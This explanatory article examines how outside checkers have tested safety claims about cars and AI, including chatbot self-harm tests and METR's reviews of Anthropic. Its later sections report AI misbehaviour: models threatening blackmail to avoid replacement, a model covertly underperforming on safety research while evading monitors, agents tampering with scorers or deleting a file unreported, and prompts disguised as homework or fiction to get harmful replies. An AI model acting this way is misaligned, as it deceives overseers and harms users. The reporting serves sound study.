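| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

The bottom row gives NHTSA's result, a 39% fall from 1.33 crashes per million miles before Autosteer to 0.81 after. But for the 14,260 cars in the fourth row, the agency counted 15 crashes before installation and no miles. For the 8,881 cars in the third row, it left out all of the miles driven between the two readings, about 59 million. Leaving out miles raises a crash rate, and these omissions raised the "before" rate much more than the "after" rate.

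Fairly modest assumptions about the missing miles eliminate the fall. If half of the 59 million miles were driven before installation and half after, the fall shrinks from 39% to about 21%. If the 14,260 cars also drove an average of 1,700 miles each before they received Autosteer, the fall disappears.

Among the 5,714 cars with exact readings, the crash rate instead rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This showed that NHTSA's conclusion depended on how it had handled gaps in the data, but not that Autosteer caused crashes. The cars were not a random sample, and allowing only for chance, the increase could be anywhere from about 4% to 143%. The data also left out any cars that were scrapped after a crash before they could receive the software, which would make the earlier period look safer than it was.

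Quality Control Systems Corp. raised several of these doubts itself. It said it could not judge whether Tesla's data were trustworthy, and that its model had produced the odd result that cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed. It also suggested a better comparison, with Teslas of the same models and years that never had Autopilot. The firm said nobody had paid for the lawsuit or the analysis. NHTSA told reporters it was reviewing the findings "with interest", according to Insurance Journal (2019).

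The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of the IIHS, had meanwhile studied the same question with insurance records that didn't come from Tesla. It found 13% fewer collision claims on cars with Autopilot enabled, but no significant change in other claims, including those for injuries. In a later investigation, NHTSA found a trend of avoidable Autopilot crashes involving hazards that would have been visible to a driver, and Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen driver warnings. These crashes don't establish a crash rate either, so Autosteer's effect on safety remains unknown.

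### How a diesel test went wrong for Volkswagen

The outsiders who exposed Volkswagen had expected good news about diesel cars. Diesels in Europe were emitting far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the rules allowed, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that carmakers could do better. The ICCT gave a laboratory at West Virginia University about $69,000 to test European diesels sold in the United States, where limits were stricter, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, a set of slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The researchers were not hostile to the technology, and they describe themselves in the slides as "diesel guys".

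In spring 2013, researchers fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 and drove them on five California routes covering cities, highways and hills. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* reports that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly met the limit, except on hills, where it emitted about 10 times that amount.

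Both Volkswagens then passed the official test in a California government laboratory, emitting half the limit or less. During the Passat's test, the team ran its portable equipment beside the laboratory's to check that an instrument fault hadn't caused the high road readings.

Cars work harder on real roads, so higher emissions there than in the laboratory don't prove cheating. Dan Carder, director of the West Virginia University laboratory, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a difference of three or four times would not surprise him. A factor of 35 was much harder to explain, especially since the BMW, also a diesel, had stayed within the limit on most roads. Three cars are too few to estimate a whole fleet's emissions, but the results justified asking Volkswagen for an explanation.

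In September 2015, after federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the emissions test. Neither carmakers' own tests nor the government's spot checks, which covered a few dozen vehicles a year, had caught the problem. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* describes how the software recognised a test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and the air pressure, then turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the standard, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, which put the number of cars at about 482,000 and credited the outside researchers with raising the question.

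### Alarms about runaway cars

In the 1980s Audi, another Volkswagen brand, faced a much less reliable accusation. Owners of the Audi 5000 reported that it shot forward at full power while they were pressing the brake. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, pushed for a recall. In November 1986 the television programme *60 Minutes* showed an Audi's accelerator pedal moving by itself, but an expert had rigged the car by pumping compressed air into its transmission.

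In 1989 a study for NHTSA concluded that most drivers who reported sudden acceleration had probably pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. It also found that a faulty idle control could make an Audi surge briefly, which may have startled some drivers into hitting the wrong pedal. But the brakes could hold the car even at full throttle. Audi's American sales fell from about 74,000 in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991.

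Similar accusations against Toyota in 2009 and 2010 were partly right. Loose floor mats could trap the accelerator in some models, and in others the pedal itself could stick. Some safety consultants and plaintiffs' lawyers argued that faulty electronics were also opening the throttle. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate, and in 2011 they reported no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases, though they could not rule one out. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury blamed the software for a fatal crash. The following year Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion and admitted that it had misled the public about the mats and pedals. The critics were right to distrust the company, but nobody has confirmed their theory about the electronics.

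In both cases, much of the alarm came from complaints. Complaints can reveal a defect, but they are a poor measure of how common it is, because people file more of them after a frightening story on television. They also rely on drivers' beliefs about which pedal they pressed, which can be wrong.

### What the successful checks had in common

These are famous cases, so they can't show how often outsiders are right. They do suggest that outsiders don't need a large budget, since the emissions test cost less than many new cars do now.

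## Why do AI companies and campaign groups report opposite figures about the same chatbots?

Anyone can open an account and test a chatbot, but outsiders can't see other people's conversations. Campaign groups therefore write their own dangerous prompts and count the bad replies, while developers, who can see the real conversations, decide which facts about them to publish.

### Three percentages about ChatGPT

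In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company also tested an updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It rated 91% of the replies as meeting its own standard, up from 77% for the previous version.

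A few months earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, had published much worse results. Its *Fake Friend* (2025) reported that 53% of ChatGPT's replies to prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs were harmful.

| | OpenAI: users at risk | OpenAI: quality of replies | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
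| Figure | 0.15% | 91% | 53% |
| Percentage of what? | People using ChatGPT in a week | Replies in a test on suicide and self-harm | Replies to 60 prompts, each sent 20 times |
| Who wrote or chose the prompts? | Ordinary users | OpenAI, which looked for hard cases | The group's staff |
| Who graded? | OpenAI | OpenAI's automated graders | The group's staff |
| Exposure | A week of ordinary use | None, test only | None, test only |
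| Model | Whatever users had | Updated GPT-5 | GPT-4o, an older model |

The 91% and the 53% can both be accurate, because they describe different models answering different questions. Neither set of questions resembles ordinary use. OpenAI chose conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and warned that its error rates did not represent normal traffic.

A rough calculation suggests that harmful replies may be much rarer in ordinary use than in either side's tests. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 44% of the replies to those messages were harmful, as they were for the campaign group's prompts on suicide and self-harm, about 1 in 4,500 of all messages would get a harmful reply. If the rate were 9%, the share of replies that missed OpenAI's standard in its own test, the figure would be about 1 in 22,000. Both estimates are unreliable,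 because many people who mention suicidal thoughts are not making requests like those the group's researchers made. But a critic could truthfully say that a chatbot fails half the time, while its maker could truthfully say that more than 99.9% of its messages are fine.

OpenAI came close to publishing a more useful number, the share of real conversations about suicide in which ChatGPT replies badly. It said that its update and other safeguards had cut substandard replies in them by about 65%, but it did not give the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both cuts of 65%. By September 2026 more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.5 million people. A bad-reply rate of 3.5% would then affect about 50,000 people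 a week, and a rate of 0.35% would affect about 5,000.

The 0.15% is uncertain because rare events are hard to count. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is at risk, and OpenAI's software finds every one of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. About half of the flags would be false, so a simple count would be about twice the true figure. Grading the chatbot's replies is also difficult. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

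### Sixty prompts, 1,200 replies

The campaign group's researchers first opened accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and talked to ChatGPT for up to two hours each. The 53% comes only from a second stage, in which they sent the same prompts through OpenAI's API, a connection meant for software developers. These prompts were not tied to a teenager's account, and most did not mention an age. One researcher labelled the replies, a second checked the labels and a third helped to settle disagreements. They counted a reply as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it included a warning.

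The 1,200 replies are weaker evidence than 1,200 unrelated replies would be, because they came from only 60 prompts. Of those prompts, 36 produced harmful replies about 89% of the time, and the other 24 produced none in 480 attempts, so the result depends almost entirely on which prompts the researchers chose. Their list runs from a request for a month-long plan of near-starvation diets to questions a school nurse might answer, such as whether skin-picking delays healing. The prompts were not drawn at random from a larger collection. Even if they had been, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, compared with 3 for 1,200 unrelated replies.

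But the bad replies were real. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, and PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that ChatGPT typically gave a warning but then provided detailed, personalized plans. This is enough to show a fault, but not how often teenagers encounter it.

### The tests of 2026

In November 2026 the group published another test, *Safety Not Found*, which removed one weakness of the earlier study by using accounts registered to 13-year-olds in four countries. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41% of 120 initial prompts received harmful replies. The share rose to 82% after the researchers retried the prompts that hadn't, using disguises such as homework or fiction.

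About 49 prompts worked immediately, and about 49 of the other 71 worked after being disguised. The 82% is the share of prompts that eventually succeeded, and further attempts could only have raised it. It may be a reasonable estimate of what a determined teenager could get out of ChatGPT. But the group said on social media that ChatGPT gave harmful advice "82% of the time with simple bypasses", which sounds like a share of all replies. The fall from 53% to 41% also doesn't show that ChatGPT improved between the two studies, because the accounts, the number of prompts and the model all changed.

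The group says its 2025 research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The article calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm.

Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, published its own assessment in October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The group's testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers, and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. They also reported that some advertised protections worked, including refusing explicit sexual roleplay. This concession is notable because the group wants OpenAI to stop marketing the product.

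The assessment's figure of two parent alerts in 450 prompts is hard to interpret. *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports the figure and adds that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two alerts may well be too few, but the figure isn't a failure rate, because no parent would want an alert after every prompt. It would be more useful to know how many conversations should have set off an alert and how many of those did.

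Slingshot has used a campaign group's test to promote its mental health chatbot, Ash. The company tried the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts on Ash and ChatGPT 5.2. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT replied harmfully 42% of the time and Ash 6%, or 12% when testers tried to get around its safeguards. All the models did well on direct questions about suicide. However, a count of harmful replies doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused to answer anything would get the best possible score.

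OpenAI's MentalHealthBench is meant to measure helpfulness as well as safety. The company built it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, and says that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. The benchmark should give a fuller picture of a model, but because its conversations were selected, it can't show how often the model causes harm in ordinary use. Companies' and campaign groups' results may differ partly because they test different kinds of request. In August 2026, the outside evaluator Transluce found that the newest models almost never encouraged suicide, but sometimes still helped when a request looked like creative writing.

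### The surge in child-abuse reports

Counts of reports can mislead even more than test results. American technology companies report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse whose form has a single box marked "Generative AI". NCMEC received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. In July 2025 the *New York Times* published the new figure under a headline saying that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill then cited the article.

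The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn had doubted that the figure meant what people thought. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that, as Bloomberg found in January 2026, about 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, or 78%, came from Amazon, which had been scanning its AI training data for matches with a database of known abuse images. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner to flag even loose matches so as not to miss anything, which produced a high percentage of false positives. Amazon's reports therefore concerned existing images of real victims, or no abuse at all.

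The size of the jump was itself a warning, because Amazon and all its subsidiaries had made only 64,195 reports of any kind in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg investigation. NCMEC complained that Amazon's reports did not include the files. Amazon replied, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had told NCMEC in 2024 that it would not have enough information to make its reports usable. Pfefferkorn blames both Amazon and NCMEC. NCMEC had known since at least early 2025 that companies ticked the box for different reasons, yet it published the total without a breakdown.

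This could happen without anyone lying, because Amazon risked far more by missing abuse images than by reporting too many, and NCMEC had good reason to draw attention to what looked like a growing threat. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) later gave a breakdown for the whole year.

| AI-related reports to NCMEC in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's reports, with no usable information | 1.1 million |
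| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without text prompts | Over 145,000 |
| Too little information to tell how AI was involved | Over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded image and a prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data, excluding Amazon's reports | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | Over 7,000 |
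| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | Over 3,000 |
| Total, which exceeds the sum of the rounded rows | Over 1.5 million |

Fewer than 1 report in 200 was clearly about someone who had made or possessed AI-generated abuse material. The problem is still not negligible, because about 400,000 AI-related reports came from sources other than Amazon, compared with at most 67,000 the year before. Pfefferkorn took the Bloomberg investigation as good news, since it suggested that reports of AI-generated material were rare, but she wrote before NCMEC released these figures. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* also says that its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies that submitted files had labelled only about 11,000. So the companies' count of AI-related reports overstated AI's role, but their labelling of files understated it.

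Some of the remaining growth may come from companies looking harder or reporting more. NCMEC gives that explanation for the rise in child sex trafficking reports from online platforms, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after a new law expanded what platforms had to report.

### A campaign estimate that held up

The Center for Countering Digital Hate produced a much sounder figure in January 2026. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was editing photographs of real people for users of the social network X, many of whom asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. The group took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classed 12,995 images in the sample as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children.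 From these counts, the group estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in total, including about 23,000 that probably showed children.

Because the sample was random, these totals describe what Grok actually produced, whereas the 53% figure could not describe ChatGPT's overall output. The margin of error from sampling is only about 1% either way for the 3 million total. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, with a plausible range of 19,000 to 28,000.

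The definition of "sexualised" is a bigger source of doubt. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the group included anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, so an innocent picture of a swimmer might count. The figure of 3 million is also not a count of victims. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, the group acknowledged that without the original photographs and the prompts, it couldn't tell which images Grok had edited, whether they were already sexualised or whether the people in them had consented.

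Other people could check the estimate because the images were public. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 of them and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The campaign group's 65% also included men and children, and its estimate for women alone was almost 2 million images, or a little over 40%. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), from another nonprofit, found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which implies a figure of about 43% for women. The three teams got similar figures for women despite using different samples and definitions.

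The campaign group had reasons to want a high number. Musk had sued it in 2023 over research into hate speech on X, and his appeal was pending after a court dismissed the case. But the group would have had trouble exaggerating much, because journalists could count the same images. By contrast, nobody outside OpenAI can draw a random sample of ChatGPT conversations.

### When developers publish bad news

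Developers publish alarming results too. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave its own and other companies' models control of a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and many of the models threatened to expose him. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly failed to detect it.

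Anthropic's results have the same limitation as the campaigners' tests of ChatGPT. Its percentages were shares of runs through an invented scenario, which the researchers had designed to leave the model few options besides blackmail. The percentages don't measure how often AI systems blackmail people in real offices, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case.

Companies might publish these findings because their researchers found something worrying and wanted to warn people. Sceptics suspect marketing, since a model that can plan blackmail also sounds impressively capable. Others suspect lobbying. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) describes the cynical view that industry leaders emphasise or even overstate the risks so that regulators will see them as the only people who can manage those risks. The companies could then gain more control over their own oversight.

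Marketing is a poor explanation for OpenAI's report, because few customers want a model that may secretly do bad work. It explains Anthropic's experiment better, and that experiment also did the company less damage than it might have because rival models behaved in much the same way. Lobbying is harder to rule out in either case, since a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still benefit from the rules it recommends. Hiscott also argues that AI companies have become more secretive about their safety results, so the public may be seeing only some of the bad ones.

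Readers can't determine motives, but they can check whether others can repeat the work. Anthropic released the code for its experiment, so other researchers can run and alter the scenario. OpenAI's investigation began with its own staff's observations, which outsiders can't examine.

### What the ape-language studies got wrong

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) doubt that experiments of this kind show as much as people think. They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and saw human abilities in their animals that probably weren't there. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed film of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated what a teacher had just signed.

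Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on scheming, which they say relies too much on anecdotes, lacks proper control conditions and a clear theory, and describes models in terms that assume human-like intentions. They add that much of this research comes from a small, close-knit community whose members already expect very powerful AI soon. These researchers may not gain financially from an alarming result, but it would support what they already believe.

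The criticism is fair for some experiments, but Anthropic's included a control. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the models' goals and the company's, the models almost never used blackmail. Researchers can also run a model through the same scenario thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which nobody could do with Nim. A firm deciding whether to let an AI system handle its email needs to know what the system might do, whether or not it has anything like an intention.

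The objection that the models were just playing a part in an obviously artificial story is harder to answer. Anthropic found that Claude resorted to blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence against play-acting, but what a model writes about a situation may not match how it treats it.

OpenAI's 2026 study comes closer to what Summerfield and colleagues recommend. After the behaviour appeared in real work, the company compared matched coding tasks, framing them as safety research in one version and as research on making models more capable in the other. The model completed less of the work in the safety version. OpenAI linked this to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause.

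## How have the outside checkers of AI models done so far?

Outside evaluators of AI have a short record. They have shown several times that a developer's evidence was weaker than its claim, but they have had more trouble finding out whether the claim was true. One of the best-documented disputes was about a maths test. Developers use scores on tests of this kind to judge whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, and those scores can go wrong in the same ways as safety numbers.

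### The maths test that OpenAI paid for

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems whose answers it kept secret. A month later OpenAI reported that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch AI did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about the funding.

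The first disclosure about the FrontierMath benchmark left out OpenAI's access to the problems and answers, which mattered more than the money. In a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained that most people believed only Epoch AI would see the problems and run the test. Epoch AI then explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had the answers, except for a planned set of 50 whose answers Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor.

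Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, according to Fortune (2025). The contract excuses only part of the silence, because Epoch AI says it was allowed to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu also described the 50 held-back problems as if they were already in use, but a forum user, bruce, pointed out in *bruce's Shortform* that the set didn't exist yet.

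In April 2025 Epoch AI tested o3 itself and got a score of about 10%, below the 25% that had made the headlines. OpenAI had not made up the higher figure. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that the company's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings" (Gülen, 2025), meaning that the model did far more computation on each problem.

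Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might also have used better supporting software, or that the gap came from the problems, since OpenAI had used 180 and Epoch AI used 290. If the 290 included the original 180, the choice of problems can't fully explain the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on those. The two organisations may also have tested different versions of o3. But *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32% in OpenAI's tests and 11% in Epoch AI's, so the way each organisation ran the models probably mattered a lot.

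The low score o3 got on Epoch AI's test is some evidence against the obvious suspicion that OpenAI had trained it on the answers, because a model that had memorised them should have reproduced them on that test too. The evidence is weaker if the released o3 was a different version from the one OpenAI tested.

Epoch AI's 10% was a better guide to what an ordinary customer would get, but OpenAI's 25% may have been more useful for judging danger, since the people to worry about include those with the money and skill to get the most out of a model.

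Epoch AI's FrontierMath test had a larger fault that took longer to emerge. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI said it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. Its 2026 audit corrected errors in 42% of them, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models' scores rose but their ranking stayed broadly the same, so the test had compared models fairly well while understating what they could do. Secrecy kept the problems out of training data but made the mistakes harder for other mathematicians to find.

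Epoch AI handled its sponsor's role badly. To its credit, it has since published a score less than half the one its sponsor reported, and an audit that found many mistakes in its own test.

### A survey of 16 people

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has done the most detailed public checks of a developer's safety claims. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The main worry is that AI could speed up work on AI, so that more dangerous systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them.

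Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The model had done so well on most of the company's own tests of this ability that those tests could no longer rule it out.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the survey could not support the claim. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 people would have given the same answer whether they put the chance at 1% or 45%.

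Five of the 16 participants chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged them to clarify their answers, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

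Some of the five respondents may well have misread the question. But Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied more risk, so anyone who had chosen the low answer by mistake stayed in the count. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR also criticised the survey's wording, because Anthropic had asked staff about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

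METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the absence of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original report. Anthropic could veto the review but removed nothing from it. METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey.

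The review also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but research could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. A better survey would not have closed this gap.

### What later evidence showed

Six months later METR reported something close to that. Anthropic had given it far more access than before, including internal measurements and interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the abilities of the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and says that METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing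 AI research. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

The result is more believable because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published its own estimate of at least 1.5 times, which was not far from METR's. But outsiders can't follow all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

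METR had doubted in May that staff could judge how much AI was helping them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to take their estimates more seriously. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better software, so doubling its overall pace would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so on a simple model in which labour and computing matter equally, they would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff had informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are close, but each step of the calculation rests on a rough assumption.

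| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 automating research | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from models pursuing goals nobody intended | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research, as of July | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold |

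The first verdict is from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The third is from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they described as fairly lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The last is from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

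METR accepted the company's conclusion about risk all four times. Its agreement would not be evidence about the risk if it would have agreed however dangerous the models were. METR's criticisms make such automatic agreement unlikely, especially the one about the threshold, since Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. But nobody knows whether the four verdicts were correct. No catastrophe has happened, but one would also have been unlikely if the risk had been ten times as high as METR thought and still small.

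METR's tests are also becoming less useful. In May, the tests helped METR accept a conclusion that Anthropic had failed to establish. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic. The same month, METR tried and failed to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on its own, according to the forum post *The perilous state of frontier AI*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

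### The programmers who thought they were faster

METR's distrust of staff surveys came from an experiment it had published in July 2025. METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%.

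This result suited almost nobody. AI companies were selling such tools as time-savers, the programmers had misjudged their own work, and people who feared that AI would soon speed up its own development had also expected otherwise. METR was founded to study dangers of that kind, yet it published a finding that made one of them look more distant.

The estimate was imprecise, with a margin of error from about 2% to 39% slower, and it applied only to early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their projects very well. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, but either difference could have been due to chance.

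By then the experiment was becoming less reliable. Some programmers would no longer take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial understated its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. It called the new data weak evidence, said the true speed-up was probably larger, and began changing the design. Given METR's own correction, the 19% figure should not be quoted as a fact about today's tools.

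### Grades from a campaign group

The AI Safety Index gives AI companies school-style grades. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for limits on AI development, and low grades help its case. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

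In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got a D or D-minus. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from very powerful AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on 35 indicators, and eight outside experts graded the companies. This limits the institute's control over the grades, though some of the experts share its aims. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, had signed both the letter and the statement.

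The index is useful for finding out which companies have published a safety plan or protected whistleblowers, and readers can check those facts. The grades are harder to interpret because they measure a company's policies and openness, and nobody has shown that a company with a C+ causes less harm than one with a D. In 2026 both of the top-graded companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Companies that search their records carefully will find more incidents to report, so these admissions don't refute the grades.

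### Who cheats least?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures what models do. One of its 17 benchmarks puts AI agents through 25 ordinary work scenarios and counts how often they cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

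| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is much less certain. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would get 4%. The two Claude models score only slightly more than that, and the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

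Other evidence suggests that the differences come from how developers train their models. CyberScoop reported that more capable models were not more likely to cheat in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that the researchers blamed training methods. Gray Swan's results fit this explanation, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

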